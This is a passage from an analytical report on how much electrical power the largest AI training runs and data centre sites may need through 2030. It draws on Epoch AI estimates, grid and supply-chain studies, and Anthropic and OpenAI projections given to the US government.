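Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its errors have been smaller in practice. It was almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and its other results were between 77 and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of this reference data, which partly explains the agreement.

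Overall, it estimates that four-fifths of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. For New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, so the ranking of the three largest sites is uncertain.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, so the cooling model doesn't cover them.

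Outsiders can only partly check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis has a rival model that also uses satellite images, but sells it to companies.

Epoch AI may also have missed sites. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. It has looked hardest for the largest sites, mostly in the United States, so much of the missing capacity is probably in smaller ones. It estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

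### Planned sites compared with the forecasts

The largest site that Epoch AI expects to be completed is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. In the same year, New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico should reach 1,750 MW, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana should reach 1,632 MW. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in 2027. Together these sites would have 9.1 GW of IT power, so a single 9 GW cluster in 2030 would be about as large as all five combined.

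Fairwater's cooling brings its facility power to about 2.7 GW, at the ratio of 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for companies like Microsoft. That is ahead of the 2 GW that Pilz and his colleagues extrapolated for June 2028. But much of the growth has already happened. From New Carlisle's 1,037 MW on 6 November 2026 to Fairwater's completion in mid-May 2028 is 1.52 years, so the record would grow by

(2,263 ÷ 1,037)^(1/1.52) ≈ 1.7x a year

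Starting from the later figure of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, it would grow by 1.5x. Both rates are below the 2.3x of the past two years, and both are subject to measurement error. If New Carlisle's true capacity were 1.4 times higher or lower than estimated, the first rate would be 1.3x or 2.1x.

| Growth of the largest site | IT power, start of 2030 | IT power, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned growth, measured from Colossus 2 (1.5x) | 4.4 GW | 5.3 GW |
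| Planned growth, measured from New Carlisle (1.7x) | 5.2 GW | 6.6 GW |
| Annual doubling from Colossus 2 (2.0x) | 10.6 GW | 14.5 GW |
| Doubling every ten months from Colossus 2 (2.3x) | 16 GW | 24 GW |

With a cooling ratio of 1.2, the first two rows give 6.4 to 7.9 GW of facility power in June 2030, somewhat less than the paper's 9 GW. The last two rows give far more because they start from a site that is already ahead of the paper's schedule.

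The planned growth is better evidence for 2028 than for 2030. Epoch AI includes a future site only if construction has begun and the project has a good chance of completion, which in practice limits its list to the next two or three years. Among the sites it had studied by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A company could therefore start building a very large site in 2027, too late to be on the current list, and still open it before 2030.

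Slower growth in power wouldn't necessarily slow growth in computing capacity. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to then bring computing capacity back to its trend, and estimated that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the 1,632 MW in the November ranking describes the same stage of construction, Hyperion would need about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 845 at Colossus 2. Newer chips could then more than double the computing capacity of the largest site with only a third more power.

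### Delays and larger announcements

Construction schedules have slipped, but not badly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) listed five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, in March, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Estimates based on the IT figures and the usual ratios for cooling put three of the five, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, above 1 GW by late November 2026.

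Prometheus was at 0.8 to 0.95 GW, and the Fayetteville site, which Epoch AI now calls Fairwater Atlanta, was at 0.75 to 0.9 GW. The estimates are uncertain enough that either could have passed the mark. Colossus 2 was also late. In early April, two months after its forecast date, it had 38% of the computing capacity it would have in late November.

Colossus 2 could not immediately use all the power available to it. Six months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025, 200 MW of capacity was running there and the company had secured the power to deploy more than 1 GW that quarter, according to SemiAnalysis research reported in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power did not pass 1 GW until November 2026, more than a year later.

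Fairwater Wisconsin, on which the growth calculation depends, has also been delayed. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the whole site to be operating by September 2027, but it now expects this to happen seven to nine months later. The first phase opened by mid-April 2026, close to the forecast of March, but Microsoft had paused work on the second phase in January 2025. If the site were delayed by another nine months, the growth rate measured from New Carlisle would fall from 1.7x to about 1.4x a year. In general, Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early completions.

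Companies and governments have announced larger projects than Fairwater. An older Epoch AI database lists plans for a 5 GW campus in the United Arab Emirates and a 3 GW site in South Korea. It also lists a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, in Saudi Arabia. The developer expects the first 300 MW there in 2028, and the database gives 2031 as the planned date for the campus. An announced total like Neom's can be a final size that the campus won't reach by 2030.

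Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 proposals worldwide in the first half of 2026 for sites of more than 100 MW. It also reports growing difficulties with power, equipment supply and local opposition. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), the developers of the largest proposed sites plan to generate all their electricity off the grid, which avoids the wait for a connection but requires them to build a power plant as well.

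Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency has counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of a little over 0.5 GW each. The total is much more than one 9 GW run would need, but a developer would have to link many sites to use it for such a run, and most of the sites belong to other companies.

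### Why a site's capacity doesn't give the power of a run

Several companies may share a site. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, and OpenAI and Microsoft share Fairwater Atlanta. The company using a site can also change. By June 2026, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, where xAI had trained Grok 3.

Even a company with a site to itself needs some of the chips for inference and experiments. The site may also lack a single cluster for a large run, since Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, which have 20.4 GW of facility power in total, average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

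Distributed training can cause the opposite error. In June 2026, Epoch AI called clusters made of several campuses uncommon and said that developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. But Pilz and his colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 across several AI supercomputers and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Both models were at the frontier when they appeared. The two accounts may just differ on how far apart clusters must be to count as separate.

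*Trends in AI Supercomputers* has the only comparison of training runs with clusters over a long period. It estimates the computing speed each of the largest runs needed by dividing training compute by duration and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times that speed. The speed that runs needed grew by 3.4x a year and the speed of clusters by 3.0x, a difference that is not statistically significant. The growth of clusters has therefore been a good guide to the growth of runs.

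That ratio of ten to one doesn't hold for every run. Grok 3's cluster had at least 100,000 H100s, half of the 200,000 chips at Colossus when the team measured it in March 2025. If the largest run uses between a tenth and a half of the largest site, a 9 GW site in 2030 would correspond to a run of 0.9 to 4.5 GW. The paper's 9 GW would then imply a much smaller training run than the 9 GW on the median path in EPRI's white paper.

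### How much power the largest runs of 2026 used

Developers have published no power figures for the largest runs of 2026, so the nearest guide is Grok 4, from 2025, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known run. If its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP took 100 days on H100s with 8-bit numbers, at the efficiency of the 150 MW cluster described earlier, the run needed

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 126 million watts

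With 16-bit numbers it needed about 220 MW. Both figures are small compared with the 1.7 GW that Colossus 2 could draw by late November 2026.

Applying the old ratios (a tenth to a half of facility power) to Colossus 2 suggests that a 2026 run might have used roughly 0.17 to 0.87 GW. The white paper's growth rates, starting from 80 MW in January 2025, give 0.4 to 0.6 GW for the end of November, which is within that range. Both ranges are inferences, and a developer could have exceeded them by using a whole site.

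| Date | Largest run, from the white paper's growth rates | Largest site, facility power |
|---|---|---|
| End of November 2026 | 0.4 to 0.6 GW | 1.7 GW, operating |
| Mid-May 2028 | 1.1 to 2.9 GW | 2.7 GW, planned |
| Start of 2030 | 4.1 to 16.4 GW | 5.3 to 6.3 GW, if planned growth continues |

On these numbers, the run forecast for late 2026 would take up about a third of the largest site. By mid-2028, the upper end of the forecast would slightly exceed the capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin, which is also too small for the 5 GW run that Anthropic has described to the US government. By 2030, only the lower part of the range would fit on one site, and the median of 9.5 GW would need at least two sites of the largest size.

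A separate projection by Epoch AI would bring that point forward. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run in two years could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if scaling continued. Such a run would need 2.1 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's power per H100-equivalent, or 1.1 GW at the level implied by the plans for Hyperion. Of the future record-holders in Epoch AI's June list, only Cedar Rapids would be large enough to host the run by the end of November 2027. It would have an estimated 3.5 million H100-equivalents if its owner finishes the phase scheduled for the middle of that month on time.

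## Estimates of how much power a run could obtain by 2030

Extending past growth can produce a forecast that requires more electricity than anyone could deliver, so some researchers have tried to estimate how much power one developer could obtain for one run. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024. It examines four things that could stop training compute from growing about fourfold a year: electric power, chip production, training data, and the delays that build up when a run has to perform many steps in sequence. It concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was the most likely limit, followed by chips.

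### From Llama 3.1 to a 6 GW run

The researchers first calculated how much power a run would need if training compute kept growing on trend. They started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 after training it on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, that cluster needed 27 MW. If training compute grows 4.1x a year for six years, the largest run will use about 5,000 times as much compute, which gives the figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

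Power grows much less than that, because Epoch AI expected chips to perform about four times as many operations per watt by then, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the gain. It also expected runs to become three times longer, which would stretch Llama 3.1's 72 days to about 216:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

The published figure of 6 GW implies that power grows about 2.4x a year, which is within the range of growth rates behind EPRI's later forecast of 4 to 16 GW. That figure depends on all three power savings. The same run would need about 11 GW if developers stayed with 16-bit numbers, or 17 GW if they kept runs at 72 days.

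### What one campus could supply

Epoch AI estimated that a single American campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, based on projects that companies were discussing in 2024. At the low end, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its campus in Pennsylvania. At the high end, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus called Stargate that might need 5 GW.

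A campus can take its electricity from a neighbouring power plant or from the grid. The researchers found at least 27 American plants with more than 2.5 GW of capacity, but other customers had probably contracted for much of the output. A new plant of more than 3 GW takes about five years to build. Two utilities wanted to limit Amazon's contract to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let the company avoid its share of grid costs.

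The researchers used Northern Virginia as a guide to how much power a local grid could supply. It is the largest data centre hub in the United States, with nearly 300 data centres and about 5 GW of connected capacity, which they expected to reach around 10 GW by 2030. A 10 GW campus would need as much power as all the region's data centres combined in 2030, so they thought local supply anywhere was unlikely to exceed that. A 5 GW campus could complete the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run only if the run lasted more than 300 days. In 100 days, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

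A site passed 1 GW in 2026, reaching the low end of the range. The high end is less certain, because the largest site now under construction should reach only about 2.7 GW in 2028. OpenAI now uses the name Stargate for a group of seven American sites rather than a single 5 GW campus, and Epoch AI expects the group to exceed 9 GW in total by 2029.

### What a network of sites could supply

A developer that spreads a run across the country can draw on several regional grids. For this case Epoch AI estimated 2 to 45 GW, with a central figure of 8 GW. The calculation starts with American data centres of every kind, which had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise that to about 90 GW by 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other non-AI uses would need 60 GW of it, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its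 share into one run:

30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The one-third figure is Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the beginning of 2024. The 80% figure assumes that companies use about as much computing for inference as for training. If training compute grows fourfold in a year while inference needs only as much as the previous year's training used, training gets 80% of the total.

An 80% share, though it seems high, is compatible with the evidence Ostrovsky cites that final training runs took less than a quarter of developers' research computing, because a run that occupies 80% of a company's chips for 100 days uses only 22% of the company's computing for the year.

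The growth rate is a bigger source of uncertainty. AI gets only what the other uses leave, so a modest change in the growth of total capacity makes a large difference to the run. The researchers considered growth of 10 to 30% a year achievable. With their other central assumptions held fixed, that gives:

| Annual growth of all US data centre capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest run |
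|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 92 GW | 32 GW | 8 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

The central case now looks too low. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips worldwide was already 30 GW at the end of 2025, and *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will reach 50 GW in 2030. If one run could still take 26% of the total, 50 GW would support a 13 GW run.

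### The case for five-gigawatt clusters

In October 2024 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require the ability to build 5 GW clusters within five years. It put the growth of training compute at roughly 5x a year, higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 4.1x, and asked how much of that growth developers could achieve without larger clusters.

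Longer runs and higher utilisation accounted for much of the past growth in training compute. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, but its cluster was only about six times as fast. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and utilisation rose from 20% to 33%.

The Institute for Progress thought developers would soon exhaust the gains from better utilisation and longer training runs. Perfect utilisation would yield only 2.5 times as much compute from the same cluster. Longer runs could yield another 4.4x compared with GPT-4, up to a limit of about 14 months, beyond which developers would do better to start later. Together these gains come to 11x, which would cover 18 months of compute growth at 5x a year before clusters had to grow.

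The 5 GW figure itself comes from companies' plans, above all the supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering for 2028. The Institute for Progress judged these plans to be in line with the growth in compute. The assumptions of the 2024 Epoch AI study offer a way to check. Its 24-fold saving over six years is about 1.7x a year, so compute growth of 5x would make power grow by

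5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.9x a year

Power would grow from Llama 3.1's 27 MW in 2024 to about 6 GW in 2029 and 18 GW in 2030. Five gigawatts is therefore a reasonable estimate for five years of 5x growth, but a sixth year would triple that figure.

The Institute for Progress expected these clusters to span several campuses, because delivering gigawatts to one place is difficult. It also expected American power generation to grow by only 30 GW by 2030, while AI data centres worldwide could need 130 GW more. New transmission lines took about ten years, so it recommended that developers generate power on site.

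### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

A year later, in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov worked out how a developer could train one model using 10 GW spread across many sites. The subtitle mentions a dozen sites, but the detailed design has 23. Each is next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and they stretch from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia. One of the plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks.

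Every site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's numbers. The sites would then combine their gradients and all make the same adjustment before starting the next batch. They would need to exchange only gradients, but they would have to do so after every batch, and chips might sit idle until the gradients arrived.

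The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, a 100-day run has about 1.8 million batches and can spend 4.8 seconds on each. Sevilla and Troynikov wanted synchronisation to take no more than about 5% of that time, or roughly a quarter of a second. It has two main parts:

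- **Delay along the cable:** 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds
- **Time to send the gradients:** 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

Sending the gradients takes about 220 milliseconds in total. Even if the chips sat idle during that time, a 100-day run would take less than five days longer. The run would need a bandwidth of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimated that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together, these are less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centres, excluding chips.

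The batch size is the design's weakest assumption. Larger batches mean fewer synchronisations, but beyond a certain size, increasing them further does little to improve training. The design's batch of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from published research, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was trained with batches of at most 63 million. Batches that small would each take only 270 milliseconds to process, so 220 milliseconds of synchronisation could lengthen the run by 80%. More bandwidth would shorten the synchronisation but wouldn't reduce the 24-millisecond delay.

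The design also leaves almost no margin for power, because the spare capacities of the 23 plants add up to 10.03 GW and the run would need all of it. These capacities are annual averages, and plants like Rock Springs have less to spare when demand on the grid is high, so the data centres would have to cut their use at those times or find other power. Sevilla and Troynikov doubted that these particular plants would be ready to supply so much, but meant the list to show that a developer could probably find that much power across the region.

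With 2025 chips, the 10 GW cluster would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but only a quarter of what the 2024 study projected for a 6 GW run, because the study assumed more efficient chips and a run twice as long.

Developers have tried the method, but at scales far below 23 sites and 10 GW. Besides the reported cases of Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5, Nvidia tested a similar approach in May 2025 by training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. In *Multicluster training*, Lockwood considers Nvidia's work to add support for several data centres to its communication software a strong sign that the technique is entering mainstream use.

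### Why developers enlarge single sites first

A network is cheap compared with the data centres it joins, but it makes a run harder to manage. Each link adds a point of failure, and engineers have to schedule work and save progress across all the sites. The developer needs permits and skilled workers in many places instead of one, and fibre that crosses state lines needs its own permits. Future training methods might also require more communication than long-distance links allow, though a single large cluster could still run them. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and link distant sites only when they must.

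Utilities may force developers to split large training runs across several sites. Requests to connect more than 200 MW took over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build lines for a multi-gigawatt customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than expected. The highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. For runs above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects developers to combine sites that range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

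### Whether power will hold back the largest runs

Analysts disagree about how much limits on power supply will slow AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) started from the premise that electricity was "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. But Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

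A company that can afford the chips for a large training run can probably afford the electricity too. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that the gas generation for one H100 would cost $1,500 to $4,000 to build and about $2,000 to run for nine months, compared with about $30,000 for the chip. A developer that paid for all its own power plants would spend at most about 20% more than on chips alone. That figure would rise to about 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper per operation faster than they are getting more energy-efficient.

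Much of the existing grid is also idle outside peak hours. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, who found 76 GW of spare capacity for new data centres that agree to reduce their power use during 22 hours a year. A training run can do this more easily than a service with users waiting for answers.

Getting the power in time is the harder problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Grid policy for the AI demand surge* estimates that a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build and four to five years to connect to the grid. New transmission often takes seven to twelve years. At that pace, a grid connection requested in December 2026 would be ready between December 2030 and December 2031, too late for most training runs forecast for 2030.

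Power plants also have to wait for grid connections. At the end of 2025, more than 2,060 GW of generation and storage capacity was in the queue, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by Quartz (2026). Developers completed only 13% of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2019. At the same rate, about 270 GW of the 2025 queue would be built, though much of it could arrive after 2030.

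Companies can avoid both waits by generating power on site. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. But by June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) had forecast in *US Grid Constraints*, written for SemiAnalysis, that on-site power would supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They agree that the grid can't expand fast enough, but they found that the limited production of large gas turbines by GE Vernova and Siemens was far easier to overcome than many had feared, because companies such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä supplied alternatives.

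*The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, is more pessimistic. It reports that lead times for large transformers have grown from months to years, and that markets are even tighter for gas turbines and for the piston engines some companies use instead. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* identifies weak points in the supply of electrical equipment for both on-site projects and the grid. Alternative generators can relieve a turbine shortage, but a data centre that uses them still needs the other electrical equipment.

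Public opposition could also slow construction. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that data centre demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, and that voters have added to the strain. These percentages exaggerate the national gap because data centres use only 4–5% of American electricity, so their growth adds about 1% a year to total demand, although other users also need part of the grid's 2%. Local objections matter more for a single run, since a developer can lose a multi-gigawatt site even when the country has enough power.

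### What reforms could add

TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* reports that companies plan to add about 300 GW of American power capacity by 2030. In 2026, RAND estimated that only 82 GW would remain after allowing for cancelled projects, retiring plants and unreliable output. Grid-connected projects account for 33 GW of this, close to the 30 GW of growth that the Institute for Progress expected in 2024. The other 49 GW is generation on customers' own premises.

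RAND estimates that reforms could free another 92 to 297 GW. It based this on the 17 of 66 barriers to expansion that the federal government could plausibly help remove by 2030.

| Reform | Capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and use of federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Faster grid connections and fuller use of existing ones | 65–130 GW |
| Better use of existing transmission lines | 0–7 GW or more |
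| Backup and on-site generation | 11–106 GW |

Grid connections make up most of the low estimate. More than a third of the high estimate comes from backup and on-site generation, which in many cases would support the grid only during emergencies. That could help a training run keep going through a peak in demand, but it doesn't replace a plant that runs for 100 days. The reforms also depend on each other. RAND points out that faster permits achieve little if projects then wait years for a connection.

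The SemiAnalysis forecast is hard to reconcile with RAND's baseline of 82 GW for all users. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect annual additions of American data centre capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. At a constant percentage growth rate, additions over the five years would total about 236 GW, nearly three times RAND's baseline. Either companies will build on-site generation much faster than RAND assumed, or many of those data centres will open late.

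Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that the best-supplied developer could put 26% of American AI capacity into one run. At that share, a 4 GW run would require 15 GW of AI capacity in the country, a 10 GW run 38 GW, and a 16 GW run 62 GW. Only the last exceeds the 50 GW that Horton cites for 2030. Horton's warning is mainly about the years after 2030, because the same growth rate would require 500 GW by 2035.

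Location limits the power available to a training run more than the national total does. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* estimates a national shortfall of only about 15 GW against 85 GW of requests for new data centre capacity by 2030. But a disproportionate share of the planned data centres are in regions with the least power to spare, such as the mid-Atlantic grid run by PJM. Of the 22 sites that RAND assessed, the Stargate site and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and a federal campus in Kansas City ranked highest. A single 5 GW campus needs enough power, land and local support in one place, so a developer that can link several sites can more easily build where power is available.

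## What developers told the US government

Companies that train frontier models plan their own training runs, so they don't have to infer the size of future runs from past trends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice given the US government projections of the power a single training run would need. In March 2025 it projected 5 GW by 2027, and in July it projected 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. Both times it was also asking the government to help it get the power.

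### Anthropic's projections of March and July 2025

In early 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions for a national AI plan. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would require networked computing clusters drawing about 5 GW. It applied this figure to each of the leading developers and concluded that the United States would need tens of additional gigawatts within three years, plus substantial further power for inference. It suggested a national target of 50 GW of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

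Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (21 July 2025) lowered the company's projection for 2027. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, and gave no reason for the change. The 5 GW run had moved back by a year, but the earlier date, "by 2027", could mean the beginning or the end of that year, so the delay could be anything from a few weeks to almost two years. In March, the national target was 50 GW of additional power by 2027. In July, Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW in total by 2028, which is less new construction over a longer time.

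The description of the hardware also changed, from networked clusters, which can be on several campuses, to a single data centre for one run. Anthropic explained in July that developers train the largest models mainly within single data centres. Supplying 5 GW to one site is much harder than supplying it across a network of sites. Anthropic acknowledged that building that much generation beside a data centre by 2028 would be difficult, since even the largest American nuclear plants produce only 4 to 4.5 GW.

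Anthropic's wording also changed in a smaller way, from clusters "drawing" 5 GW in March to data centres with 5 GW of capacity in July. If a run's average draw is about 80% of its peak, as in the single-server measurements, a run averaging 5 GW would need about 6 GW of capacity. Anthropic may not have intended this distinction.

The July figures also applied only if "the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential". In the same report, Anthropic wrote that the country was not on track to meet AI's energy needs by 2028. It expected a gigawatt-scale data centre to take up to two years to build, so a site would need its permits by 2026 to operate in 2028. Utilities would also have to connect new power plants in two to three years instead of four to six. Anthropic's 5 GW is therefore the power it would use in 2028 if these obstacles were removed, and it gave no figure for what it expected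 otherwise.

### The basis for 5 GW

Anthropic supported the 5 GW figure by citing the expectations of leading AI developers, the views of other experts, and its own projections. For the developers' expectations, it cited an October 2024 article by the law firm DLA Piper that describes what "leading AI companies" expect. For the expert views, it cited the Institute for Progress, whose own 5 GW figure came mainly from companies' plans. Both outside sources therefore draw at least partly on AI developers, so they provide less independent support than they appear to.

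The third source is the most valuable, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic published no figures for the training compute, hardware efficiency or length of the run it had in mind. The assumptions in EPRI's white paper can at least show what a 5 GW run would mean. With efficiency growing at 1.42x a year and runs lengthening by 15% a year, a run in mid-2028 would last about 163 days, or 1.41 × 10⁷ seconds, and achieve about 8.9 × 10¹¹ operations per second per watt:

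5 × 10⁹ × 1.41 × 10⁷ × 8.9 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 125 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, released three years earlier, and implies growth of 5x a year. A run of only 100 days would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, implying growth of 4.3x a year. Historical growth is estimated at 4.2x a year, with an upper bound of 4.9x. Anthropic could therefore have arrived at its 5 GW figure without unusual assumptions, but other combinations of compute, efficiency and duration would give the same figure.

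The power levels can be compared directly with the white paper's median growth of 2.6x a year, assuming Anthropic's dates refer to the middle of each year.

| Middle of year | Median growth from 80 MW in January 2025 | Same growth from Grok 3's 150 MW | Anthropic, March 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.9 GW | 1.6 GW | 5 GW | 2 GW |
| 2028 | 2.3 GW | 4.3 GW | none given | 5 GW |

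Anthropic's July figures grow by 2.5x a year, almost the same rate as the white paper's median path, but are more than twice as high. They are about ten months ahead of that path, whereas the March figures were almost two years ahead. Most of the remaining difference disappears if the path starts from Grok 3 instead of the fitted trend line.

Anthropic gave no figure of its own for 2030. If power grew 2.5x a year after its mid-2028 run, the largest run would reach about 20 GW at the start of 2030, above the white paper's range of 4 to 16 GW. But Anthropic also reported that other developers and experts expected a 5 GW data centre for one model at some point between 2028 and 2030. Those sources could have had much slower growth in mind, since power multiplies almost sevenfold in two years at the median growth rate. A first 5 GW run in 2030 would be close to the bottom of the white paper's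 range.

### From one run to 50 GW

In July, Anthropic assumed that "a handful" of American companies would each need about as much power as it did for their most advanced runs. At 5 GW each, four or five companies would need 20 to 25 GW, which is Anthropic's estimate for frontier training in 2028. The estimate holds even if the companies train at different times, because each would need its own capacity, but it requires all of them to match the leader's 5 GW. If two companies trained with 5 GW and three with 2 GW, the total would be 16 GW.

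The estimate of at least 50 GW for all American AI doesn't come from this multiplication. Anthropic took it from other organisations' forecasts for 2028:

- **SemiAnalysis:** 80 GW of IT power for AI worldwide, including 56 GW in the United States
- **RAND:** 117 GW for AI worldwide
- **Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory:** 74 to 132 GW for all American data centres, most of it for AI

The United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centres use worldwide. That share of RAND's total is a little over 50 GW. The SemiAnalysis figure excludes cooling, and multiplying it by the usual peak ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 67 to 78 GW. Anthropic's total was therefore at the low end of the forecasts it cited, but its date was two years earlier than that of Epoch AI, which considers more than 50 GW plausible for the United States in 2030.

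If the largest runs used 20 to 25 GW of the 50 GW total, 25 to 30 GW would remain for inference, experiments and smaller developers. This fits Anthropic's statement that many people expect inference to use at least as much power as training. But the total doesn't confirm the forecast of a 5 GW run, since American AI could need 50 GW even if no run drew more than 2 GW.

### What OpenAI asked for

In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had made a case to the White House for building 5 GW data centres in several states. The figure referred to the size of each site rather than to a training run. DLA Piper published its article a few weeks later, so Anthropic may have had OpenAI's proposal partly in mind when it cited "leading AI companies".

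In October 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House science office calling for 100 GW of new American energy capacity every year. According to Anthropic, China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added about a tenth as much. OpenAI was therefore asking for more than twice the 2024 American rate of construction. AI companies would share this electricity with every other user, so the target is weak evidence of the size of OpenAI's next model.

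| Statement | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | 5 GW | One site |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 5 GW by 2027 | One run on networked clusters |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 50 GW more by 2027 | National target for AI |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | One run in one data centre |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | 20 to 25 GW in 2028 | All frontier training in the United States |
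| Anthropic, July 2025 | At least 50 GW by 2028 | All AI in the United States |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 100 GW a year | New American capacity for all users |

OpenAI's more recent plans also concern sites. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI will build a 3.2 GW data centre in Georgia that should open in 2028, and hopes to start building a 10 GW one in southern Ohio. The Ohio project could require up to $500 billion of debt, and Nvidia might guarantee up to half.

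The largest projects planned by Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI are also sites, while Google's multi-gigawatt agreements with Anthropic cover chips that Anthropic will use as a customer.

### Private knowledge and commercial interest

Anthropic's projections are worth taking seriously. A developer has to reserve chips and buildings years before it uses them, so in mid-2025 Anthropic must already have been considering its needs for 2027 and 2028. It also knew how its unreleased models were improving with more compute, which outsiders could only guess from published results.

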